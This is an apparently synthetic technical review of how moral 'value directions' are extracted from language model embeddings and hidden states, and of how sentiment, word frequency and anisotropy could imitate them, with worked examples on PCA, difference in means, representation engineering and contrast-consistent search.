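# Separating moral valence from sentiment, word frequency and anisotropy in language model representations

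## What a value direction is and what could imitate one

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of many dimensions. Researchers have found straight lines through this space along which descriptions of kind and honest acts lie towards one end and descriptions of theft and killing lie towards the other. A value direction is such a line, together with a choice of which end counts as good.

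It is less clear why the acts fall in that order. Kind acts are mostly pleasant too, the words for them may be more common than the words for crimes, and the points in a model's space are not spread evenly around its centre. Any of these could help to order a list of acts roughly as a moral ranking would. The cause matters once somebody uses a direction in practice. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan et al., 2021) used one to screen the words that GPT-2 was about to produce. A screen that sorted by pleasantness instead might block a doctor's honest diagnosis and let through a cheerfully worded scam.

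### Vectors, projection and cosine similarity

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each. It then passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer changes a token's vector based on the tokens around it, so "shot" has different numbers in "a flu shot" than in "a warning shot". The vector at a given token after a given layer is called the hidden state. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) also use this term in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, and in the models they study, the answer depends on the hidden state of the last token. Other researchers combine the vectors of all the tokens into a single vector for the sentence, called a sentence embedding. "Representation" covers both hidden states and sentence embeddings. A representation usually has hundreds or thousands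 of unlabelled coordinates.

Two coordinates are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "help a neighbour" have the representation (4, 3) and "rob a neighbour" the representation (−4, −3), and take the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. An act's score is the projection of its representation onto the direction, which we calculate by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. Helping scores 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8, and robbing scores −4.8.

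Cosine similarity is the same sum divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Each act's vector has length 5 (the square root of 16 + 9), so helping has a cosine similarity of 4.8 / 5 = 0.96 with the direction and robbing has −0.96. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions to 1 for vectors that point the same way, and it is 0 for vectors at right angles. Unlike projection, it doesn't depend on a vector's length, so a third text at (8, 6) would also have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but its projection would be 9.6 instead of 4.8.

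Schramowski and colleagues scored phrases in this way with BERT, an early language model from Google. To find the direction, they put a short list of verbs into questions such as "Should I lie?" and used principal component analysis to find the line along which the questions' vectors vary most. A phrase's score is its projection onto that line, rescaled so that "killing people" gets −1.0. "Killing time" gets 0.4, "helping" 0.5 and "helping a thief" −0.2, so the score depends on more than the verb. The scores also agree fairly well with people's yes-or-no answers to the same questions, with a correlation of 0.78 for 29 students and 0.79 for 234 online participants, where 1 is perfect agreement.

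"Moral" in this work refers to what people judge to be right or wrong. Schramowski and colleagues adopt a descriptive definition and add that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong". These judgements also depend on who is asked. "Eating meat" scores −0.6 on BERT's direction, but the students split evenly over it and the online participants were strongly in favour. A value direction that matched one group perfectly would record that group's opinions, and the correlation would not show whether those opinions were correct.

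The "should" questions are a further complication because they evidently mix several kinds of approval. All the students answered yes to "having savings" and "having fun", presumably because both are sensible or enjoyable, not because they are duties. On the direction, "having fun" (0.3) scores higher than "helping old people" (0.1), though a single pair of phrases proves little.

### Right, pleasant, and well spoken of

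Moral valence is how right or wrong people judge an act or a trait to be. Affective valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the thing described is. Sentiment is the positive or negative attitude that a text expresses through its wording, and it can differ from moral valence. "He pulled off a gorgeous little fraud" describes a wrong in admiring words, and "the miser finally coughed up what he owed" describes an honest payment in scornful ones.

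People can apply these standards separately to the same act. In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) had students rate actions such as recycling and shoplifting, either by how right or wrong they were or by how good or bad they would be for the student personally. The students switched standards after every 13 actions without difficulty. Across three experiments, one of which used pleasantness as the non-moral standard, moral ratings were faster and more extreme than non-moral ratings of the same actions, and more closely tied to the view that everybody or nobody should act that way. In the first experiment, however, the average moral and personal ratings were almost identical (4.07 and 4.04 out of 7). The study shows that people can switch standards, but it provides much less evidence about how often the standards disagree.

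Cases of disagreement are easy to construct:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Cooking a birthday dinner for a lonely neighbour | Telling a patient that she has cancer |
| Wrong | Enjoying a holiday on a stolen credit card | Beating a stranger in the street |

Some jobs routinely involve unpleasant duties. Andiappan's *Causing harm but doing good* describes "necessary evils" in healthcare, which are acts that hurt someone for the greater good of that person or of society, such as giving an injection or a cancer diagnosis. Yet ordinary test lists contain very few acts that are unpleasant but right, or pleasant but wrong.

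Hardly any of the episodes in Shirai and Watanabe (2024), *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, were rated moral but unpleasant or immoral but pleasant. They wrote 389 short episodes from daily life and the news, and Japanese participants rated each one from 1 to 9 for pleasantness and for morality. The two ratings correlated at 0.96. Among about 150 episodes of good conduct, none had an average pleasantness below 4.66, and among a similar number of violations, none had an average above 5.17. The midpoint of the scale is 5, so the few exceptions were all close to neutral.

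Part of that correlation may come from the question. A stolen holiday is pleasant for the thief and for nobody else, and a participant who has just read about a betrayal may call the episode unpleasant because it is a betrayal. Anyone who writes test items for the mismatched cells has to decide whose pleasure counts. The same study also contains episodes in which nobody does anything right or wrong, and there the ratings do come apart. Unpleasant events of this kind averaged 3.43 for pleasantness but 4.99 for morality, almost exactly neutral. (Pleasant ones did get a small moral bonus, at 5.83.)

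Material written for language models has the same gap. For *Value Entanglement*, a study of whether models confuse moral goodness with other kinds of goodness, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had a language model rate their moral test sentences for morality and pleasantness, and the two ratings correlated at 1.00. They then wrote new sentences that put good deeds in miserable circumstances and bad deeds in agreeable ones. The correlation fell only to 0.57 in one set and 0.67 in the other. *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)* provides separate ratings of pleasantness and morality for 2,941 images, but reports that some combinations of ratings are hard to find.

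A list containing only pleasant right acts and unpleasant wrong ones cannot show whether a value direction tracks morality, pleasantness or a blend of the two. Suppose, unrealistically, that the first coordinate of every representation recorded how right an act is and the second how pleasant it is, with the pleasant right acts at (2, 2) and the unpleasant wrong ones at (−2, −2). The moral direction (1, 0) and the pleasantness direction (0, 1) would both give the two groups scores of 2 and −2, while the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), which blends them, would give about 2.8 and −2.8. All three directions sort the list without error, and adding more acts of the same two kinds would not distinguish them. The cancer diagnosis, a right but unpleasant act at (2, −2), does distinguish them, because it scores 2 on the moral direction, −2 on the pleasantness direction and 0 on the blend.

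### Three rival explanations

Pleasantness is the most obvious rival to moral value, because it ranks the items on most test lists in the same order. Some evidence also suggests that emotional colouring affects models' moral verdicts. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared ratings of the same situations with and without added emotion. Most models rated the conduct as more acceptable when the added emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. When people rated 100 of the situations, only one annotator showed both shifts. These results concern the models' answers, and emotion could affect a direction inside a model less or more than it affects the answers.

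The direction could also be tracking how common the words are. If "help" and "love" occur far more often in the training text than "embezzle" and "maim", and if a word's frequency affects its vector, then a line from common to rare words will put these four verbs in the morally correct order. A similar problem could arise with whole sentences, because a description of an atrocity may be improbable as well as wrong. Cho and colleagues tested this in one model using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, and found only a weak correlation with the model's morality ratings (−0.15, not statistically significant). This reduces the concern for their sentences, but not for lists of single verbs, where word frequency could have a larger effect.

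Anisotropy, the uneven geometry of the representation space, can also imitate a value direction. Representations tend to share a large common component, which distorts comparisons between them. In the example above, "help a neighbour" and "rob a neighbour" were exact opposites, with a cosine similarity of −1. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of both gives (14, 3) and (6, −3) and raises their cosine similarity to about 0.78, although the difference between the two vectors is unchanged. Anisotropy need not put good acts at one end of a line by itself, but it can if the good acts on a list happen to have more of the common component than the bad ones, for instance because their words are more frequent. It can also make a direction look more prominent than the content of the texts warrants.

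### Three claims, and the evidence each one needs

Discussions of value directions often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that moral information can be decoded from a representation, meaning that some rule applied to its numbers predicts people's moral judgements. Evidence for this must include correct predictions on texts that were not used to find the rule. Schramowski and colleagues tested a direction in BERT on 966 pairs of statements not used to find it, and it picked the more acceptable statement 84% of the time. One pair contrasts shooting at a paper target with shooting at a person. Shooting at a person is morally worse but also less pleasant, so a direction for pleasantness would have got this pair right too. Showing only that a model registers whether a text concerns morality is easier still, and *How Language Models Organize and Structure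 Moral Knowledge* (2026) calls this "a low bar".

A stronger claim is that this particular direction represents moral value and not a correlate of it. Testing this claim requires texts in which morality and the suspected correlate vary separately, such as unpleasant duties, pleasant wrongs, right acts described in rare words, and pleasant or unpleasant events that are morally neutral. Adding more test items of the usual sort does not help. The controls should also be ones that a direction representing the correlate could fail. Cho and colleagues found that their moral direction did not track the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather, but a pleasantness direction might well have passed the same check, because none of these is a way of being good or bad.

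Other correlates besides pleasantness and frequency also need to be excluded. Liga and colleagues note that a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, elicits a verdict on somebody's conduct, and contains the word "morally". They therefore compared moral pairs of phrases with pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and presented each pair with and without the word. Many of the internal features that had seemed to separate moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally".

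The remaining claim is that the model uses the direction when it produces a moral verdict. Decoding cannot establish this, because a hidden state may contain information that does not affect the answer. Testing the claim requires removing the direction from the hidden states, or strengthening it, and checking whether the verdicts change more than they would with an arbitrary direction. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) projects hidden states onto moral axes and then alters them while the model runs.

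Liga and colleagues found that information can be decoded from a model even when removing it has little effect on the model's judgements. When they prompted the models to name the standard at stake in a phrase (moral, prudential and so on), the models favoured the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time. But removing or exchanging a direction that carries this information reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models they tested. An effect on moral verdicts also doesn't establish that a direction is specifically moral. In all 14 of their models, adding the same direction to the last hidden state shifted verdicts on morality, manners, prudence and the quality of objects.

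## How value directions are extracted from embeddings and hidden states

Schramowski and colleagues call their method for finding BERT's moral direction MoralDirection. Later methods mostly use the hidden states of larger models and compare texts in pairs. The result of all these methods depends heavily on which texts the researcher chooses.

### The MoralDirection recipe

An earlier method, the Moral Choice Machine of Jentzsch and colleagues (2019), did without a direction. It compared the vector of a question, such as "Should I kill people?", with the vectors of two opposite answers:

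score = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

A positive score means that the question lies closer to the "yes" answer. In *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2019) used the questions without the answers. They took the idea from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had found a gender direction in word vectors by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences between paired words. Verbs are harder to pair by moral value, because "steal" has no obvious counterpart in the way that "he" has "she", so Schramowski and colleagues applied PCA to a list of verbs instead.

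The full version from 2021 starts with 64 verbs: 24 positive (such as "smile", "hug" and "volunteer"), 24 negative ("murder", "slander", "pollute") and 16 mixed ("eat", "travel", "steal", "help"). Each verb goes into ten question templates, including "Should I …?", "Is it allowed to …?", "Is it polite to …?" and "Is it desired to …?". Sentence-BERT turns each question into an embedding, and the average of a verb's ten embeddings represents the verb. Reimers and Gurevych made Sentence-BERT by training BERT further so that sentences with similar meanings would have similar vectors.

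PCA then subtracts the average of the 64 vectors from each one and finds the direction along which the results vary most, called the first component. Without the subtraction, this component might mostly point towards the average. A phrase's moral score is its projection onto the first component.

The first component explained 25.64% of the variance among the verbs, which is a lot for one direction out of a possible 63 but leaves three quarters unexplained. The second and third components had almost no correlation with people's answers (0.03 and −0.01). When Schramowski and colleagues used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder instead, the first component explained 12.11% and the second 7.86%, and they could not find a single clear moral direction.

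### Where the scores agree with people and where they miss

The correlations of 0.78 and 0.79 with people's answers come from 117 questions. Of these, 23 contain a verb alone, 82 add some context ("kill time", "love my parents"), and 12 use "be", "become" or "have". Nearly all the verbs in these questions are also among the 64 used to compute the direction, so the correlations mainly test whether the direction works for familiar verbs in new contexts.

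The direction was right on 84.16% of the 966 pairs of contrasting statements, which are a stricter test because they come from a separate dataset. But in pairs such as the one about shooting, the more acceptable statement is also the less unpleasant one.

Some of the misses are more informative. These are scores for six phrases, with people's answers on the same scale from −1 to 1:

| Phrase | BERT's direction | Students | Online participants |
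|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

Adding "old people" lowers the score for helping by 0.4, although people approve of helping old people at least as much as helping in general. Adding "meat" lowers the score for eating by 0.7. The direction's score for keeping a gun for self-defence is wrong only when compared with the online participants' ratings, since the students' ratings were just as negative as the score.

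One possible explanation is that words such as "old", "meat" and "gun" have unfavourable associations that lower the score whatever the act. BERT's completions give this some support. When Schramowski and colleagues had it fill the gap in "Helping old people is a … behaviour", it ranked "dangerous" above "good", and for eating meat it ranked "dangerous" above "healthy". "Dangerous" describes a drawback rather than a moral fault. Word associations can't explain every score, though. "Killing" scores −0.9 but "killing time" scores 0.4, a difference that is hard to explain by adding a bonus for "time".

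### How unsupervised the method is

Jentzsch and colleagues searched a separate set of word vectors for the verbs most closely associated with general lists of positive and negative words, and Schramowski and colleagues drew on the results to choose the verbs for PCA. Because of this selection, the moral ordering PCA found may not come from the model alone, even though PCA uses no labels.

This selection favours pleasant verbs. Schramowski and colleagues (2019) observe that some of the positive verbs concern celebration or travel and others love or physical closeness. The 2021 list includes "relax", "enjoy", "cuddle" and "celebrate", none of which is normally a duty. Most of the negative verbs describe harming somebody, which is both wrong and unpleasant. The verb closest to an unpleasant duty is probably "apologize", which is in the mixed group and scored roughly neutral. A direction that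 blended rightness with pleasantness could give that score, because the rightness of apologizing would offset its unpleasantness, but a single verb is weak evidence.

The 2019 paper also compared the older question-and-answer score with each verb's association with positive and negative words. The correlation was 0.73 with the Universal Sentence Encoder and 0.88 with Sentence-BERT. Schramowski and colleagues interpreted this as agreement between the methods about socially desirable behaviour. But a score that measured only pleasantness could produce the same correlation, especially on verbs from the two extremes of the list.

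The encoder also learned from human labels. Reimers and Gurevych trained Sentence-BERT on pairs of sentences that people had marked as implying each other, contradicting each other or neither. These labels may have sharpened the contrast between opposites such as "welcome" and "attack", though they are not moral labels. Supervision alone doesn't guarantee a clear direction, because the Universal Sentence Encoder also had some supervised training.

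Schramowski and colleagues checked the effect of the verb list by drawing three random sets of 64 from the 1,000 most common English verbs. With these sets, the first component explained 14.73% of the variance on average. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.64 for the first set, 0.60 for the second and −0.01 for the third. An evaluative direction sometimes appears without a deliberate choice of good and bad verbs, which is evidence that it is fairly prominent in these vectors, but it doesn't appear reliably. The third set's failure also wasn't visible in the share of variance, which was 14.11%, compared with 14.59% for the first set.

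Another check used verbs from the Jentzsch lists that were not among the original 64. Their first component correlated at 0.92 with the original one. The direction is therefore stable as long as the verbs come from the same source, as expected if the source determines what the direction measures.

### Why PCA follows the choice of items

Some algebra explains these results. Suppose a list contains equal numbers of good and bad acts, and let d be the difference between the average vectors of the two groups. The good acts then scatter around a point that is d/2 from the overall average, and the bad acts scatter around a point that is d/2 away on the other side. Let S be the covariance matrix within each group, a table of how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The covariance matrix of the whole list is

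S + dd′/4

where dd′ is the table of all products of two coordinates of d. Along any direction u of length one, the variance of the scores is therefore

u′Su + (u · d)²/4

The first term is the scatter within the groups, and the second comes from the gap between them. If the scatter is the same in all directions, only the second term depends on u. It is largest when u points along d, so the first component lies along the line joining the two group averages. PCA finds the difference between good and bad acts without labels because the person who wrote the list put two separate groups into it.

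For example, suppose the scatter has a variance of 1 in every direction and d has length 4. The variance is then 1 + 16/4 = 5 along d and 1 at right angles to it. If the texts also differ in length, and this adds 8 to the variance in some direction at right angles to d, the variance there is 9. The first component then tracks text length, and the second tracks the moral difference. Something like this could have happened with the third set of random verbs. A list of clearly good and clearly bad verbs makes d long, so the first component is more likely to track the moral difference. It should also raise the first component's share of the variance, consistent with the rise from about 15% to 26%.

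The derivation doesn't depend on what d consists of. On an ordinary list, the good acts are also the pleasant ones, so d will contain a moral part and an affective part if the model represents both. Suppose the two parts are equally long and at right angles to each other:

d = c × (moral direction) + c × (affective direction)

The length of d is then c√2, and its cosine similarity with both the moral direction and the affective direction is c/(c√2), or about 0.71. This is the diagonal from the earlier example, on which the cancer diagnosis scored 0. If the affective part is twice as long as the moral part, the cosine with the moral direction drops to 0.45. If the parts are equally long but have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, it is 0.87.

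A list with equal numbers of pleasant right acts, unpleasant right acts, pleasant wrong acts and unpleasant wrong acts would change the result, because morality and pleasantness would vary independently. With even scatter, the first component would then follow whichever makes the larger difference to the vectors, so it could be purely moral or purely affective. If the two differences were equally large, the first component could equally well be either of them or any mixture.

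### Difference in means and other uses of labels

When the texts are labelled, difference in means is a more direct method. It subtracts the average representation of the bad texts from that of the good texts. The result is d itself, however uneven the scatter is, so variation in text length can't dominate the direction as it can with PCA. On a list balanced across the four kinds of act, the method also removes the affective part, because pleasant and unpleasant acts are equally common in both groups. On an ordinary list, the labels "right" and "wrong" divide the acts in the same way as "pleasant" and "unpleasant", so the subtraction returns a blend of the moral and affective parts.

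A linear probe, such as logistic regression, instead learns the weights that best predict the labels, so it may give a small weight to a coordinate that differs between the groups but is noisy. On an ordinary list, a probe can still use whichever property predicts the labels more easily, as the other methods can.

### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues adapted the approach to models that generate text. They call their procedure for reading a concept linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes it as a foundational technique and notes that users fit either a supervised probe or PCA.

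Zou and colleagues first put each scenario in a prompt that names the concept. For morality, they instruct the model to consider "the acceptability of the action" in the scenario. They record the hidden state at the last token, where the model is about to answer. They then group the scenarios into pairs, subtract one hidden state from the other, scale the differences and apply PCA to them. The first component is the direction, which they call a reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. Finally, they use labels to decide which sign of the direction counts as good.

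Subtraction helps when the two texts in a pair are alike in everything but the concept, because the shared topic and wording largely cancel and the scatter S shrinks. If the pairs are random, the covariance matrix of the differences is twice that of the original vectors, so PCA would find the same first component as it would without subtraction. Zou and colleagues report better results with matched pairs, although random ones were often satisfactory. A matched pair that contrasts a pleasant right act with an unpleasant wrong one still differs in both pleasantness and rightness.

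Zou and colleagues extracted directions for several concepts in this way, including two kinds of value. The direction for morality reached 85.0% accuracy, and the direction for utility, meaning how desirable a situation is, reached 81.0%. For utility, they prompted the model to consider "the happiness" in a scenario, so that direction is close to affective valence by design. The prompt matters, because accuracy on the utility scenarios fell sharply without it. A prompt that names acceptability may therefore make moral information more prominent at the last token than happiness. Scoring the same unpleasant duties and pleasant wrongs on both directions would test this directly.

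For utility, Zou and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing the direction in Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. Logistic regression predicted the labels best, but strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed the model's behaviour. Difference in means did best across all the tests, and PCA also did well. One of the simplest methods was to subtract the representation of the word "Hate" from that of "Love". They used a sentiment classifier to judge whether adding a direction had made the model's continuations more desirable. Sentiment is a reasonable proxy for happiness, but the classifier couldn't validate a moral direction because it might rate a cheerful account of a fraud as desirable.

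Zou and colleagues found an error similar to BERT's low scores for guns when they built an indicator of immorality and tracked it while a model generated text. The indicator responded when the text discussed threatening children with a firearm, but also to the words "use the gun" in harmless output. They suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and that the indicator may not reliably track intent. In their truthfulness experiments, a small fraction of runs using PCA did much worse than average, which they attribute to samples in which the first component captured a superficial feature of the texts. This is the case in the algebra above where another source of variation exceeds the difference of interest.

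### Contrast-consistent search

PCA finds the largest source of variation, whether or not that is the property of interest. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to improve on this with a method called contrast-consistent search. It looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels for which statements are true. The method relies on the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true, which Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a model to satisfy.

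The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Their hidden states differ partly because the last words differ and partly because one text is true and the other is false. To remove the effect of the last word, the method subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from each "Yes" hidden state, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then turns each hidden state into a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the text is true. This number is called p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

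Training adjusts the probe to make the following sum as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could answer 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Training doesn't determine whether a high number means true or false, so in their tests Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

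Across ten datasets and five models, the method's average accuracy was 71.2%. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, even after a correction for their general preference for one answer, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also applied PCA to the differences between the "Yes" and "No" hidden states, without the consistency requirement, and got 70.1%. Most of the method's accuracy therefore seems to come from the paired texts rather than the consistency requirement.

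One could use the same method to look for a moral direction, with questions such as "Is it wrong to break a promise?". Consistent verdicts on whether an act is wrong reverse under negation, but so do consistent verdicts on whether it is pleasant, so reversal alone does not distinguish the two.

### Why consistency does not identify the feature

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that this problem arises with any property that divides the questions into two classes, such as "this act is pleasant" or "this question mentions an animal". Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for those that don't. If a probe has p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, its consistency term is zero because the two numbers add up to 1, and its confidence term is zero because one of them is always 0. The probe therefore achieves the best possible result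 by answering every question with h.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than perfectly confident, using a slightly corrected confidence term that treats answers near 0 and near 1 alike. Given any trained probe and any other way of dividing the questions, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ wherever the probe's answer differs from the desired one. This flips those answers but leaves the value of the training objective unchanged, so the objective can't favour truth over any other division of the questions.

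The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can only use properties that lie along a direction in the hidden states, and training may favor some of these over others. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested experimentally what the methods find in practice.

In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind. Contrast-consistent search, PCA and a clustering method all did well on the ordinary prompts. Farquhar and colleagues then added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. PCA and clustering now sorted the prompts by the added word, as did many of the contrast-consistent search probes, some without error. The model still represented the sentiment of the reviews,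 but less prominently than the added word.

PCA on differences was affected even though both texts in a pair end with the same added word. Subtraction would cancel the word's effect if the hidden state were a simple sum of contributions from each word, but the added word evidently changes how the model represents the label before it. Careful pairing therefore reduces unwanted variation but can't guarantee its removal.

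The second experiment was more realistic and included a deliberate distraction. The prompt introduced a character called Alice and gave her opinion of each review, chosen at random to be positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction does not necessarily represent her beliefs, since it could encode whether her word matches the label at the end.

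What the methods find depends on the prompt, the data and the model. When the prompt only implied that Alice would give wrong answers about companies, almost half of the probes from contrast-consistent search matched her implied answers, but PCA and clustering mostly did not. On a task about the topics of texts, the correct answer remained more prominent than "Banana" or "Shed", and PCA found it. With an instruction-tuned version of Google's T5 model, Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods followed it. Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to choose among prompts.

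The random distractions in these experiments were easy to detect because they were unrelated to the correct answer and accuracy collapsed. Pleasantness would be much harder to detect. It correlated at 0.96 with morality in the Japanese episodes, so a method that switched from morality to pleasantness would lose very little accuracy on similar material. Removing the most obvious feature first does not help either. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that contrast-consistent search removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but that the next most prominent feature need not be knowledge.

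In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested the method on 16 models using pairs of harmful and safe statements. One pair contrasts the claim that women are too emotional to lead with the claim that they are effective leaders in many fields. Each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives four probabilities per pair. From these, they calculate whether the probe gives similar probabilities to agreeing with the safe statement and rejecting the harmful one, and how far it accepts or rejects both statements at once.

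Many of their pairs differ only by the word "not". As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the two measures by about 0.27 and 0.32 on average, while negated pairs differed from freely reworded ones by only 0.03 and 0.07. The probe evidently responds to the meaning of the negation, not just to an extra word. But "not inferior" is also kinder than "inferior", and the harmful claims tend to be false. A probe for sentiment or truth could react to the missing "not" in the same way, so the control doesn't show that the probe has found harmfulness. Accuracy also reached 75% in only 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models' layers.

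## Anisotropy: how it is measured and where it comes from

PCA, difference in means and linear probes all use a model's vectors, which in nearly every language model are spread unevenly around the origin. Unrelated texts often have a cosine similarity far above zero. A space is isotropic if its vectors point equally often in every direction, and anisotropic otherwise. Anisotropy takes several forms, which have different causes and show up on different measures.

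### Two formulas

The most common measure comes from Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, who drew words at random from different contexts and averaged their cosine similarities:

A = average of cos(x, y) over random pairs of representations x and y

In an isotropic space, the positive and negative similarities cancel and A is 0. If the space has many dimensions, the similarity of a single pair is usually close to 0 too. With BERT's 768 coordinates, the similarities between random directions have a standard deviation of about 0.04.

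Ethayarajh used A as a baseline for other similarities. In a layer where random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99, two uses of "dog" with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than the average random pair, although they would look nearly identical without the baseline.

The other measure compares the length of the average vector with the average length of the vectors:

R = length of the mean vector / mean length of the vectors

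*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) calls this the mean-norm ratio. It is 0 when the vectors cancel out and 1 when they all point the same way.

If all the vectors have length one, the cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product, and the average inner product over all pairs is the squared length of the mean vector. In a large sample, A is therefore R squared, so a ratio R of 0.9 corresponds to an average cosine similarity A of 0.81.

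The relation fails when the vectors differ a lot in length, because longer vectors have more weight in R but not in A. Suppose 99 vectors of length 1 point evenly in all directions and one more vector has length 1,000. The mean vector has length about 10 and the mean length is about 11, so R is 0.91, but A is close to 0. A few tokens with huge values could have this effect in a real model.

### Offset, outlier dimensions and concentrated variance

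Both formulas measure directions from the origin, so they mainly detect whether the whole cloud of points lies to one side of it and reveal little about the cloud's shape. For example, the four points (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 and a mean-norm ratio of almost 1. Yet they are spread evenly around their centre, (10, 0), with half of the variance in each coordinate.

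The points (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are centred at the origin and R is 0, but 99% of the variance is in the first coordinate. A measure based only on the spread of variance would rate the first set as isotropic and this one as highly anisotropic, the opposite of R. IsoScore (Rudman et al., 2022) is one such measure. It depends only on the covariance matrix and not on the mean, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) note in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*.

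Even "share of variance on the first component" can refer to either feature. Ethayarajh used this share as a second baseline, with the formula

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

where the σ's are the singular values of a table that has one representation per row. The formula as written does not subtract the mean first, so a common offset raises the share. For the four points around (10, 0), it gives 99.5%, while PCA, which does subtract the mean, gives 50%. The share that Schramowski and colleagues report for their verbs comes from PCA, so a common offset can't account for it.

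The word "anisotropy" thus covers three features of a space:

- a common offset, when all the vectors share a large component and their average lies far from the origin;
- outlier dimensions, when one or a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest;
- concentrated variance, when the vectors differ from one another mostly along a few directions.

An outlier dimension with the same large value for every text is also part of the offset, while one whose value changes from text to text also concentrates the variance. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) gives an example of the first kind in wav2vec2, a model that processes recorded speech. The average cosine similarity between its representations was 0.46. In every layer after the input, the highest coordinate mean was several orders of magnitude larger than the second highest.

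*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) also distinguishes outlier dimensions from "massive activations", which are very large values that stay almost the same in any context and carry little information about the text.

Models with similarly high average cosine similarity can differ widely in how concentrated their variance is. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) measured 21 models at the layers where different languages seemed to share the most structure. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In some models, two principal components accounted for 98% of the variance, whether the vectors had 1,024 or 5,120 coordinates. The other models needed at least 20 components to reach 98%. In the concentrated models,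 a linear probe could still identify the language of a text, but it relied on directions with little variance. The top principal components can therefore lack information that is easy to decode.

### Rare tokens and the training loss

The oldest explanation concerns output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to predict the next token. Each token in the vocabulary has one, written e. The model takes the inner product of each output embedding with the final hidden state, h, and converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Many models also use these embeddings to represent input tokens, which is called weight tying.

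Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. With the simplest optimiser, one training step changes the embeddings as follows, apart from a constant that sets the step size:

- the correct token's embedding moves by (1 − p) × h, towards the hidden state;
- every other token's embedding moves by −p × h, away from it.

Here p is the probability the model gave the token. A common token is often the correct one, so many updates push its embedding toward the hidden states and many push it away. Nearly all updates push a rare token's embedding away, because the token is almost never correct. If the hidden states share a direction, the embeddings of rare tokens all drift the opposite way.

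*Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019) found that most word embeddings end up in a narrow cone when a model with tied weights trains on a large body of text. The paper attributed this to rare and unused tokens.

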